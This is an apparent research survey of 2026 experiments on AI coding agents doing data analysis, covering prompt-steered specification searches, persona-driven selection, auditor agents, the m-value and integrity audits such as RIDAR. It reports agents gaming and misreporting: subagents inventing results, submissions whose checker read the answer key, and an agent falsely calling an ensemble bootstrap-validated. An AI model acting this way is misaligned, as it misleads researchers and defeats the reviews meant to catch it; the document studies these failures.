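Most of the responses behind the 100% in the bottom row declined to claim an effect, so the figure does not measure compliance. Their error was to call the null result credible when the sample was too small to show that. Across all 480 responses, the judge found only five that made a result look better than it was. The demand for positive signals mostly changed the tone, as it did in 90% of the responses about the null result from an adequate sample. The instruction to be critical did more damage, because it led the model to dismiss a real effect in 29 of 30 responses.

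Each row of the table is based on a single summary, so the 30 responses in a cell show how the model handled one text. The error rates could be quite different for another summary of the same kind.

### Asking the agent to look for support

One prompt did get both agents that Asher and colleagues tested to search systematically through specifications, and their estimates grew. The prompt presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty. Careful analysts do run alternative specifications for that purpose, which may be why the agents did not refuse. Balani and Panda report that the growth depended on how much flexibility the research design allowed. An observational study allows more than a randomised experiment because the analyst must choose which differences between the groups to adjust for, and each choice can move the estimate. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who receives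 the treatment, so the analyst can simply compare the groups.

Alizadeh and colleagues similarly told the agents in their immigration study to explore other defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The table compares these "confirmatory" runs with the neutral ones, with 20 runs for each agent under each prompt.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, neutral | Codex, confirmatory |
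|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that concluded "support" | 2 | 18 | 3 | 5 |
| Average share of a run's estimates that were significant in the hypothesised direction | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Claude Code's verdicts flipped from 10% support to 90%, while its estimates changed little. Codex's verdicts barely moved.

A decision rule states in advance which results would count as support. Six of Claude Code's plans used a strict counting rule under the neutral prompt, such as requiring a significant negative effect on at least four of six outcomes, but only two did under the confirmatory prompt. Claude Code quoted a rule from the plan in ten conclusions under the neutral prompt and in two under the confirmatory prompt.

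Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the flip to Claude Code leaving rules out, because they found only three runs in which it loosened one. In one, the agent declared support because 16 of 18 effects pointed in the right direction, a rule it introduced after seeing the results. Such agreement is weak evidence when the outcomes come from the same respondents. In another, the agent acknowledged that the conclusion depended on the choice of summary but chose a looser count over the nonsignificant test its own plan required.

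Missing criteria can explain only a small part of the flip. The number of plans without a criterion rose from nine under the neutral prompt to 12 under the confirmatory prompt. Under the neutral prompt, two of the nine runs without a criterion ended in support, and none of the 11 with one did. At those rates, the confirmatory prompt would have produced about three support verdicts, but it produced 18. At least ten of the 12 runs without a criterion ended in support, as did at least six of the eight with one, so Claude Code reached more favourable verdicts whether or not it had written down a criterion.

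Codex used rules that are easier to satisfy more often in its confirmatory runs. Five of these runs, compared with one neutral run, counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two measures of immigration had a significant negative effect. The runs tested each measure at the usual threshold, so the hypothesis had two chances to pass.

Human analysts' conclusions also depend on more than their estimates. Among the 73 teams, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

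Codex was easier to steer in the reproducibility study. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested a nudge that prioritized matching the published results over faithfully running the supplied code, and they report that such subtle framing can push agents into a confirmatory search. According to the blog post *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), Codex's accuracy on reproducible results rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, while its success at spotting irreproducible ones fell from 90% to 60%. An agent that aims for the published number will be right whenever that number is reproducible, so the nudge would have looked like an improvement in an evaluation with only reproducible results.

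The figures are rough. In the study's early draft, Codex's accuracy was 62.1% without the published paper and 65.4% with it, so the nudge may have added about nine points instead of twelve. The 90% is how often Codex spotted irreproducible results when it had the paper, and the fall to 60% concerns only ten results. The later version, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), still describes coding agents as becoming reliable at executing established workflows.

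### Confirmation-seeking personas and the auditor

Bertran and colleagues went furthest in telling agents to search. Besides the sceptical, neutral and convinced personas, they wrote two that told agents to seek confirmation. Both instructed them to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence, test only in the hypothesised direction, use no held-out data or corrections for multiple tests, and present the most supportive specification as the main result. The stronger version also told agents to leave the purpose of the exercise out of their reports. Both prohibited fabricating data.

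Agents with the strong confirmation-seeking persona found the hypothesis supported more often than agents with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the programming trial. The direction was the same in all four models. Confirmation seeking also lowered the reported p-values in the trial and the football data, but made little difference in the survey, where p-values varied widely under every persona.

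These gaps show how far a determined user can push an agent, but they overstate the effect of an ordinary request because the prompts specified several methods that make a result look stronger. One of these, the one-sided test, halves the p-value of any effect in the hoped-for direction.

After each run, an auditor agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the full transcript, including every tool call. It looked for faults such as invented results, the wrong target quantity or missing measures of uncertainty. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. The table gives the percentage that failed.

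| Model | Sceptical | Neutral | Convinced | Confirmation-seeking | Strong confirmation-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All models | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

The auditor removed more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs and under a quarter of the others. It found specification search and overclaimed conclusions much more often in the runs it removed than in those it kept. Removing those runs narrowed the gap between personas, especially on the programming trial, but did not close it.

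The auditor's scoring criteria may explain why a gap remained. They include whether the method suits the data, whether the robustness checks are convincing and whether another analyst could reproduce the result. None of the published criteria covers how many specifications the agent tried and discarded. An analysis can score well on all of them and still be the most favourable of fifty, because each of the fifty may be defensible on its own.

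The failure rates also depend on the model. Haiku's runs failed about as often under the strong confirmation-seeking persona (32%) as under the neutral one (29%). The failure rate alone can't show whether Haiku largely ignored the instruction or followed it in ways that the auditor accepted. Sonnet, which also runs the auditor, had the lowest failure rate with a neutral prompt. Its analyses may have been better, or the auditor may be biased towards analyses like Sonnet's. Bertran and colleagues consider how to evaluate such auditors an open question.

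### Do the three experiments agree?

Across the experiments, a stated belief changed an agent's conclusions much less than an instruction to look for support did. Only Asher and colleagues tested a demand for significant results on its own, so the finding that agents refuse such a demand comes from their 640 sessions.

The studies seem to disagree about whether pressing an agent changes its estimates. The estimates grew in Asher and colleagues' experiment, and confirmation seeking lowered the p-values in two of Bertran and colleagues' datasets, but the estimates hardly changed in Alizadeh and colleagues' study. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group measured. Bertran and colleagues recorded the one main result that each run reported, while Alizadeh and colleagues looked at every model that each run had fitted, about 53 per run for Claude Code under the neutral prompt.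 An agent could fit the same 53 models under both prompts but, when pressed, report only the one that suited the hypothesis. The full set of estimates would then be identical, although the reported result had changed. A log of every specification and the one finally reported, like the log Miao and colleagues kept for their personas, would show whether pressure changed which models the agent fitted or only which result it reported.

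Even the pool of estimates may have shifted somewhat. Claude Code's share of significant results in the hypothesised direction rose by about seven percentage points. Codex's share of significant results in the opposite direction fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this fall as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's choices, but a search for support would also produce fewer contrary results. With 20 runs per condition, neither change can be distinguished from chance.

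Asher and colleagues found more inflation in more flexible designs, which suggests that randomised experiments are among the least exposed to p-hacking. But in Bertran and colleagues' data, the largest gap in support rates, 66 points, came from a randomised trial. The smallest came from the election survey, where the analyst has to construct the variables, weight the respondents and decide which years to combine. The two findings are compatible if the gap depends on how close the data are to the significance threshold as well as on the analyst's freedom. When p is near 0.05, a slight change of method can change whether the result is significant, even if the estimate hardly moves. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the gaps reflect the strength of each underlying effect.

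They gave agents the documented specification of one human team's published analysis from the football study and let the agents depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original one, which fits the view that fewer open choices leave less room for steering.

It is also unclear whether some agents resist pressure better than others. Claude Code followed Alizadeh and colleagues' confirmatory instruction almost every time, while Codex seldom did. But Codex gave way to the nudge in the reproducibility study, and both agents gave way to the reframed request from Asher and colleagues. The model versions also differed between studies, with Codex running on GPT-5.3 in the reproducibility study and GPT-5.5 in the immigration study, so the results don't support a general ranking of the two products.

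The requests that worked all gave a respectable reason for the search. Asher and colleagues framed it in terms of uncertainty, Alizadeh and colleagues in terms of defensible alternatives, and Bertran and colleagues as a stress test. The reason given may matter more than how strongly the researcher insists, since the strong confirmation-seeking prompt was much blunter than the demands that the agents refused. None of the experiments varied the reason and the insistence separately, so this remains a conjecture. If it is right, refusals offer little protection in everyday use, because researchers often ask for alternative specifications with no wish to cheat.

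In all three experiments the researchers also fixed the question in advance. The agent in Gunsilius and colleagues' simulated employment programme could choose its outcome. It nearly always reported a significant effect, although the request did not mention significance or a preferred direction. An agent that can choose its own question may need much less pressure to reach a false finding.

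## Does bias enter through the paths tried or the result picked?

An agent that leans towards an answer can reach it through exploration, by moving towards specifications that favour the answer, or through selection, by trying a fair range of specifications and reporting the one that favours it most. The experiments on prompting could not separate the two, because each recorded either the models an agent fitted or the result it reported, whereas Miao and colleagues recorded both.

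### A hundred specifications and one report

Miao and colleagues gave agents four research questions from different fields and wrote two opposed personas for each.

| Question | Data | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for welfare? | Surveys of about 152,000 people, 1985–2016 | Wants tougher, or looser, immigration laws |
| Does coffee affect health? | A national health survey of American adults, 2013–2023 | Against, or for, coffee |
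| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | About 51,000 American high-school students, 2019–2023 | Believes, or doubts, that it does harm |
| Do gut bacteria affect body mass index? | 5,912 volunteers | Believes, or doubts, that they do |

Twenty agents took each persona, for a total of 160 runs, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, varying the outcome, exposure, statistical method, sample, period, variable construction and controls. It could see all its earlier results, and before each new round it had to explain what it would change and why. After the tenth round, it chose one of its hundred specifications as its headline finding.

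No persona told the agent to look for a particular result, and the opposed personas ended by asking for a rigorous analysis. But the prompting was stronger than the single opening line that barely affected Alizadeh and colleagues' agents. The pro-immigration persona described the agent as approaching empirical analysis from its own political perspective, and every round opened with an instruction to "recall your perspective on this research question". Every agent also had to leave 99 specifications out of its headline. The study can therefore show which way an agent leans when it has to choose, but not how often it would report selectively if it were free to report everything.

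### Separating exploration from selection

Miao and colleagues compared the two personas' average estimates in the first round, the tenth round, and the final reports. They counted any growth in the gap from the first round to the tenth as exploration, and any further growth in the final reports as selection.

Suppose two agents test the flattery method, and one believes in it while the other doubts it. In the first round, both find an average reduction of two points. By the tenth round, the believer's specifications average five points and the doubter's still average two. The believer then reports a reduction of nine points and the doubter reports one. Of the final eight-point gap, three points come from exploration and five from selection.

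In the real runs, the gap started near zero, widened over the rounds, and widened again when the agents picked which result to report, so bias entered through both the paths tried and the result picked. Because the agents were also reminded of their perspective before the first round, the near-zero start shows that a stated belief had little effect on their choices until they had results to react to.

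Two of the agents obtained the same negative estimate but interpreted it differently. This matters more in a loop than in a single analysis, because the interpretation determines what the agent tries next. An agent that accepts the estimate has little reason to change its measure of immigration, while one that takes it as a sign of a poor measure will try another and can give a good reason for doing so.

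The log shows which choices affected the results on the immigration question. One was whether to measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or as a flow (net arrivals in a period). Other choices being equal, using a stock cut the odds of a positive estimate to about a ninth, and using a flow raised them about fivefold. The pro-immigration agents' odds of using a flow were 2.2 times those of the anti-immigration agents (uncertainty range 1.1 to 4.4). Across the choices Miao and colleagues examined, the pro-immigration agents tended to favour those more likely to produce positive estimates (rank correlation 0.72).

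A weakness of the decomposition is that it measures exploration only as a shift in the average estimate. If an agent tried very different specifications, and half gave estimates far above zero and half far below, the decomposition would show no exploration. But the agent would have a much wider range of results to select from than one whose specifications all agreed. Some of the bias attributed to selection therefore probably depends on how widely the agent searched.

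### The gap without an effect

Opposed agents might disagree because the data support both answers, for example if immigration raised support for some programmes and lowered it for others. Miao and colleagues tested this by shuffling the immigration measures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey wave. The shuffle leaves the welfare answers and other variables unchanged but breaks any link between immigration and welfare support, apart from chance associations. The gap between the personas persisted, and did so again when they replaced Claude Code with Codex, so agents on the two sides were drawing opposite answers from the same noise.

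The researchers also removed the two most obvious choices by telling every agent in advance which measure of immigration and which outcome to use. A gap remained, so the choices of sample, period, controls and statistical method were enough to produce one.

### How large is the human gap?

Miao and colleagues found that, on the immigration question, the gap between the agents' reported estimates was 72% as large as the gap between 42 human teams that had analysed the same surveys. However, the human gap is a less reliable benchmark than it appears.

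The best-known evidence for a political gap among those teams comes from *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), which studied 71 teams that had stated their views on immigration law before starting work. Averages of the raw estimates differed little: 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate ones and −0.019 for anti-immigration ones. After adjustment for the researchers' disciplines, experience and team size, the gap between the two extremes grew to 0.085. Combinations of five design choices accounted for between 54% and 68% of that gap, depending on the measure of ideology. They included whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow, which countries to include and whether to combine the outcomes, and those choices also mattered for the agents. But the human data contain no record of the specifications a team tried and dropped,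 so Borjas and Breznau could not tell whether bias had affected which specifications the teams tried or which results they picked.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced these numbers but rejected the conclusion in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They argue that the way Borjas and Breznau coded disciplines effectively removed 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect loses significance once those estimates are restored. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they fitted 84 models and found a significant effect in only three, all of them close to the original. Borjas and Breznau's own specification curve had shown an effect at p < 0.10 in 88% of 883 models. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026),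 they call the claim of a coding error false and stand by their result.

Miao and colleagues instead sorted the teams by whether they had expected the hypothesis to be true, and labelled the believers anti-immigration. The argument about disciplines therefore doesn't apply directly to their 72%, but it does show that the size of the human gap depends heavily on how one calculates it. The 72% is therefore best read as "roughly comparable". The evidence that agents lean towards their personas doesn't depend on the human comparison, because it comes from agents that differed only in their prompts.

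### What can a reviewer of the finished report see?

An AI agent first checked each headline analysis and repaired its statistical inference where necessary. An AI reviewer using another company's model, GPT-5.4 in Codex, then judged the repaired version, and 86% of the reports passed. Miao and colleagues also asked people with doctoral-level statistical training to judge ten reports from each question, with three reviewers per report. A majority of the three reviewers passed 78% of these 40 reports.

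The reviewers applied a lenient standard. Their instructions defined a pass as an analysis that a competent researcher could defend as one reasonable way to answer the question, and added that "choosing differently is not a problem". The pass rates show that most reports were free of serious errors, but not that reviewers looked for selection and missed it, since nobody asked them to look for it.

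Reviewers could not have detected the selection anyway. Each received a summary of one specification, which listed the outcome, exposure, sample, controls, model and method of inference. An honest analyst who had planned that specification in advance and run nothing else would have produced the same summary, word for word, as an agent that had picked it from a hundred. Even an expert could not have told the two apart. The accompanying code would not have revealed the selection either, because Miao and colleagues told the agents to write a final script that reproduced only the chosen model, without comments.

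Rejecting flawed analyses doesn't solve the problem, because many sound ones remain. On the immigration question, Miao and colleagues added a third, neutral persona and put every specification from all three through the same review. Of roughly 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed, an average of about 73 out of each agent's 100. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate and the rest a positive one, so an agent looking for either answer could find an analysis that a reviewer would accept.

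Reviewers may do better when they judge many analyses side by side. In the human immigration project, four or five other participants scored each team's design from a verbal description, without seeing its results. Borjas and Breznau report that moderate teams' designs averaged 0.35 on a standardised scale, anti-immigration teams' 0.03 and pro-immigration teams' −0.33. The referees apparently noticed something about the more political teams' designs, though perhaps only that they were unconventional. Borjas and Breznau grant that an unconventional analysis may come closer to the truth.

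Having agents review each other does not reduce the spread of their estimates much. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses on the same stock-market data and then revise their work after written reviews from other agents. Although 42% of the agents changed their measure, the spread of estimates barely changed, because agents were as likely to move away from the typical answer as towards it. The spread collapsed only when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, mostly because they imitated them. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to counting shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

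Human readers also tend to accept the analysis in front of them. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) asked 48 people for their beliefs about a question before and after showing them an agent's work. Some saw one valid analysis that happened to give an extreme result, and others saw several with different results. Those who saw one shifted their beliefs further towards the extreme result, and when asked what they would try next, participants rarely thought of a specific alternative. Showing several paths reduced this reliance on the agent, but most of the benefit was lost when people saw nine paths instead of a sample of three, perhaps because nine are harder to take in.

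Even the one analysis that is reported may be described incompletely. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) uses the term "silent decision" for a choice that appears in an agent's code but not in its written report. A reviewer who reads only the prose can't question such a choice. Bertran and colleagues' auditor, which read full transcripts, did reject confirmation-seeking runs at more than twice the rate of neutral ones, though the confirmation-seeking agents had explicit instructions to search.

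### The m-value

If a single report can't reveal selection, a reader needs to know what other reasonable analyses of the same data would have found. Miao and colleagues propose a number for this, the m-value (short for "multiverse value"). Let *T* be the result, on the actual data, of an analysis drawn at random from the reasonable ones, and let *t*₀ be the reported result. Then

*m* = 2 × min{ P(*T* ≤ *t*₀), P(*T* ≥ *t*₀) }

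The m-value is the share of reasonable analyses that gave a result at least as extreme as the reported one, in the same direction, doubled because the result could have been extreme in either direction. It is near 1 for a result in the middle of the range and near 0 for one at the edge.

The flattery agent reported that its method cut flattery from 46% to 35%, with p = 0.025. If other agents analysed the same answers in 200 reasonable ways and only three of those analyses showed a reduction of 11 percentage points or more, the m-value would be 2 × 3/200, or 0.03, and the reported analysis would be unusually favourable. If 80 showed such a reduction, the m-value would be 0.8 and the choice of analysis would be unremarkable.

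The p-value measures how often new data, analysed the same way, would give a result this extreme if there were no effect. The m-value measures how often other analyses of the same data would give such a result, so neither can replace the other. If the method does nothing but the answers happened to favour it, nearly every analysis of those answers will show a reduction, and the m-value will be high even though the finding is false. The m-value therefore offers little protection against an agent that retrained its model until it got a lucky set of answers. Miao and colleagues suggest also resampling the choice of data set or benchmark, which would cover some of these cases.

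A procedure called Agentic Bootstrap estimates the m-value. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs and a neutral one, each persona is used for several agent runs, and every specification that passes review is logged. The estimate is twice the share of logged specifications with results at least as extreme as the reported one. For the immigration question, this took 60 runs and cost about $100, and the same specifications can be used to test any number of claims about that question.

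With three extreme analyses out of 200, the m-value's standard error is about 0.017, so an estimate of 0.03 could easily be 0.05 or 0.01. More specifications reduce this error less than one would expect, because a hundred of them come from the same run and resemble each other, so Miao and colleagues compute uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

### Results on the human immigration study

Miao and colleagues used the z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) to compute m-values for 897 estimates from the 42 human teams. The middle 95% of z-statistics from the agents' specifications ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of the estimates themselves spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as a typical analysis's 95% confidence interval, so for this question the choice of analysis mattered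 more than sampling error.

If the human estimates were random draws from the agents' distribution, 5% of them would have an m-value below 0.05.

| Share with a small m-value | Human estimates | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 13.5% | 5% expected from random draws |
| Below 0.01 | 1.8% | 1% expected from random draws |
| Below 0.05, significant estimates only | 40% | 16.7% of the agents' own significant estimates |

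One anti-immigration team reported an estimate with a z-statistic of −12.2 (p < 10⁻³³). Its m-value was 0.03, which implies that about 1.5% of the agents' specifications, or about 66, gave estimates at least as negative. The p-value makes sampling error an implausible explanation for the estimate, but it doesn't measure how much the estimate depends on the choice of analysis.

Miao and colleagues read the excess of extreme estimates as consistent with substantial selective reporting, but other differences between the human teams and the agents could also contribute to it. Each human team reported about 21 estimates rather than one headline result, so an extreme estimate may have been one of several that the team disclosed. Every specification in the agents' distribution had passed a review, whereas the human estimates only needed a usable z-statistic to be included. A team that underestimated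 its standard errors would end up in the tail of the distribution without selecting its results.

The m-value also fails to detect the most familiar kind of p-hacking, nudging a result just under the significance threshold. A result with p = 0.04 has a z-statistic of about ±2.05. Both values lie inside the agents' range, so neither would get an m-value below 0.05 on this question. The measure identifies results far from the others, and a p-hacker who needs only to reach significance has no reason to go that far.

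### Which analyses count as reasonable?

An m-value is relative to a set of analyses, and here the agents generated that set. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that in their method, a specification no agent proposed "casts no vote". In their experiment, all 150 agents estimated change over time by fitting a trend line. None calculated the average relative change from one period to the next, which 58% of human teams had done in an earlier finance project. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents to fit a trend line.

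Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave an agent running on GPT-5.2 the instructions from that same finance project, in which 164 human teams had tested six hypotheses on a record of futures trades, and ran its code on the same data. The agent seldom sampled the data daily, left out the opening and closing of the market or treated outliers, though many human teams did each of these. Its estimates were less spread out than the human teams' on most of the hypotheses. For the change in market efficiency, the lowest estimate from 158 agent runs was −6.6% a year, while a quarter of the human teams reported −6.2% or lower and a tenth reported −23.7% or lower. Measured against the agents, between a tenth and a quarter of the human teams would therefore have an m-value of zero. Some of those teams no doubt made mistakes, but it would be odd to conclude that all of them had reported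 selectively.

The same thing could explain much of the excess in the immigration study. If both sets of results followed a normal distribution and human results were spread only 1.3 times as widely as the agents', about 13% of the human results would have an m-value below 0.05 even without selection. This rough calculation doesn't fit perfectly, since it also predicts that about 5% would fall below 0.01, and Miao and colleagues found 1.8%. Still, it shows how little extra variety among people would be needed. Miao and colleagues report that about a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that the agents did not use.

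To address such doubts, they built a second set of specifications with Codex instead of Claude Code. The two sets ranked the human estimates very similarly (a correlation of 0.93) and agreed on 93% of the verdicts at the 0.05 threshold. Most estimates are unremarkable under any reference, however, which raises the agreement rate. If each set flagged 13.5% of the estimates, they would disagree on roughly two-fifths of the estimates that either flagged. Two language models may also overlook the same options, and comparing their results wouldn't reveal that.

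The usual choice of analysis can also differ sharply between models. When Gao and Xiao repeated their experiment with 35 Codex agents, 34 measured trading volume in shares, and the only one to use dollars found growth of 5.8% a year. Among the 150 Claude agents, 90 had not used shares, and the median estimate was 5.84%. A claim that volume grew by 5.8% a year would have an m-value close to 1 against the Claude agents. On the same data, its m-value against the Codex agents would be about 0.06, if none of the 34 that used shares found higher growth.

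Miao and colleagues also gave their agents a fixed list of seven things to vary. Balaji and colleagues warn that such lists can leave out real choices, citing Bertran and colleagues' study, in which about a third of 1,120 recovered analytic choices fell outside the categories prepared for them. Opposed personas also push the agents toward more extreme results, which widens the set and makes any given claim look more typical. Someone who wanted to defend an extreme result could choose personas to suit it, so the m-value is open to the same kind of flexibility it was designed to expose. Miao and colleagues accept that anyone who reports an m-value must fix and publish the protocol.

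A model also decides which analyses are good enough to enter the set. The human experts passed about as many reports as the AI reviewer (78% against 86%), but they may not have passed the same ones. In Gao and Xiao's study of ten published papers, one agent listed 1,857 options for analysing them, and another rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. In three of the papers, the agent rated the published headline choice invalid. One of these had restricted its sample using a variable that the treatment could have changed, which is a recognised mistake, so the agent may well have been right. But a paper's m-value depends on that verdict, because it compares the published result with a set that excludes the paper's own method. People can't easily settle such questions either. In the dispute over Borjas and Breznau's result, each side ran the models it considered reasonable, and the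 two sets gave opposite answers.

Finally, a correct analysis can be rare. Suppose several regions adopt a policy in different years. A common way to estimate its effect compares regions that adopt the policy later with regions that already have it, which can bias the estimate if the effect grows over time. In one of the papers that Gao and Xiao assessed, the conclusion depended on whether those comparisons were excluded. The m-value counts how many analyses agree with a claim, even if they share a mistake. If most analysts still used the common method, one who excluded those comparisons would get an unusual result and a small m-value despite doing the better analysis.

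## What do agents report when nobody asks for a particular answer?

The agents in the last two sections had a belief, a persona or an instruction that pointed towards an answer. Many researchers instead just give an agent a question, ask for a good paper, and let it decide what to report. The agent might still p-hack, because a positive finding usually makes a more attractive paper than a null result. In 2026, several groups let agents work in roughly this way and examined their reports. Some saw agents give up attractive claims, while others found integrity problems in almost every paper.

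### Two open-ended projects

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in August 2026, covers two such projects. In each, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central question of an unpublished machine-learning paper, with six days, $3,000 of model use and rented GPUs. One agent studied whether changes to a language model's weights can separate and control its personality traits. The other had to design an alarm that would go off when models that make predictions from tables became less accurate on new data. Each agent had to write a paper fit for a leading conference, which was then graded by researchers who had written the original papers.

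Beforehand, the researchers surveyed collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. Seven of 11 expected an agent to p-hack or cherry-pick its results, and four expected one to misreport an experiment or lie about its success.

The researchers then read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed, and found no significant reward hacking. Both agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. The personality agent had planned to claim that traits transfer to behaviours it had not trained, but it dropped the claim after an early test found no effect. It later gave a rival method as much training as its own, and the comparison overturned its new headline claim. In a rerun of the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the agent registered its hypotheses and again reported a negative finding.

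The main agents also launched subagents to do parts of the work, and these misreported or invented results five times. The main agents had instructions to double-check the subagents' work and caught all five cases, so none reached the final papers. Without that instruction, some might have gone unnoticed.

Some collaborators argued that settling too early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, but the researchers' narrow definition excluded both this and forking paths. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, wrote that its results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". The agent had apparently hand-picked five traits, and its results did not hold for a set of ten. It had also trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured the traits mainly by counting words from a list.

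Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. A major reason was that the agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic data and abandoned them when the tests failed. If the flattery method cut the flattery rate from 40% to 35%, a comparison with 200 questions per copy would detect the improvement only about 18% of the time, so an agent that gave up after one failure would usually discard a method that works. After several signals from inside the model had failed, the alarm agent concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". A report like this misstates what the data support, even though the agent has not p-hacked towards a positive result.

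### The alphaXiv community

In a much larger experiment, agents from 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server for twelve weeks. The laboratories supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, and the agents wrote 936 studies with code and data and reviewed one another's work. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) led with the finding that the agents did more rigorous research than humans but introduced far fewer new concepts. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how the agents handled their results.

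Twenty of the first laboratory's 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before their studies came out. They made 32 corrections, many within hours of announcing the result. This is a good sign, but it is hard to tell from it how often agents correct their mistakes, because nobody knows how many of the other agents made mistakes that they didn't find or admit.

Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Agents in this community earned the same credit for negative results as for positive ones, and other agents cited both equally often. By contrast, Gunsilius and colleagues prompted their agent for a compelling finding, and it nearly always reported a significant effect in data that contained none.

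The low share of positive results limits how much p-hacking the agents could have done, but does not rule it out. If every hypothesis had been false and every agent had run five independent tests and reported the best result, about 23% of the studies would have found support. The true share of false positives must be lower than 23%, since some of the hypotheses were surely correct.

The agents also misread their null results. Of 552 abstracts that reported a nonsignificant result, 68% treated it as proof that no effect existed. Balani and Panda's model made the same mistake with its small-sample summary. Some agents mistook equipment faults for discoveries. At one point they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a server returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

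One laboratory founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Its most useful checks came from running or reading code. When the usual referees stopped during a credit outage, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three queued submissions and found that none of it matched the paper's claims. One submission's checking program read the answer key, another's prompt already contained the functions the model was meant to find, and a script in the third replaced wrong attempts with right ones. The editor posted a warning, and within two minutes another agent checked its own paper, found that benchmark answers had leaked, and withdrew it. With the leak removed, accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer significant.

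Referees that read only the text did worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because these disclosed the limitation. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. The major criticisms overturned the headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and the minor ones did so in 24 of 120. Many of these conclusions were therefore fragile, even in a community that did not penalise null results.

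The setting may partly explain the agents' good habits. In a blind comparison with human preprints, two Gemini models gave the agents' papers higher marks for rigour and for matching claims to evidence. The overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured pipeline for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The 32 self-corrections also came from the first laboratory.

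### RIDAR's audit of 300 runs

Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, searched the full record of agents' work for violations of research integrity. They ran six combinations of coding tool and language model on 50 tasks each. Thirty tasks posed an open research question drawn from a recent machine-learning paper, ten came from past prediction competitions and ten were mathematical optimisation problems. One language model read each record segment by segment and flagged possible violations. A model from another company then accepted or rejected each one and assigned it to one of 14 types.

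The audit found 3,964 violations across 299 of the 300 runs. The most common type was "scientific reporting manipulation" (1,541 violations, 39%), in which a report misdescribes work that the agent actually did. Another 741 (19%) were "contribution inflation", which mainly means overstating how general or certain a result is.

In RIDAR, an agent can commit reporting manipulation by describing its own procedure wrongly, whether or not it searched for a favourable answer. Despite its name, the category therefore does not measure p-hacking. Leaving out unfavourable results and changing the design after seeing the results are separate types.

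One of the 1,541 cases shows how such a misdescription arises. An agent running on Qwen3.8-Max was building an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined, to recognise plant diseases in photographs. It used a greedy method, which adds one model at a time according to which addition helps most. To test whether this selection was stable, the agent repeated it on 40 bootstrap resamples, which are new datasets drawn at random, with replacement, from the original one. The models it selected came up with these frequencies:

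| Model | Resamples in which the method chose it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 38 of 40 | 95% |
| CaFormer | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| EVA02 | 22 of 40 | 55% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | never tested | – |

The agent then changed the ensemble to include ConvNeXtV2 and did not repeat the test. Its final report called the selection bootstrap-validated and said that the selected core had appeared in more than 90% of the resamples, but only Swin-L had. Based on the figures, all three tested models appeared together in between 5 and 22 of the 40 resamples.

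The agent ran a sensible check and got mixed results. In its report, it gave only the best of the three frequencies, applied it to the whole group, and extended it to an ensemble it had never tested. A reader would take "bootstrap-validated" to mean that the result was protected against a lucky selection, which was the purpose of the resampling.

RIDAR's strict rules raise the count of findings. The auditing model checked each report sentence by sentence, with instructions not to excuse a violation because it was minor, the attempt had failed or the agent had disclosed it. Each open research task required several written reports, which gave the auditor more sentences to fault. These runs averaged 17.6 findings each, compared with 7.2 for the competitions and 6.0 for the mathematics tasks.

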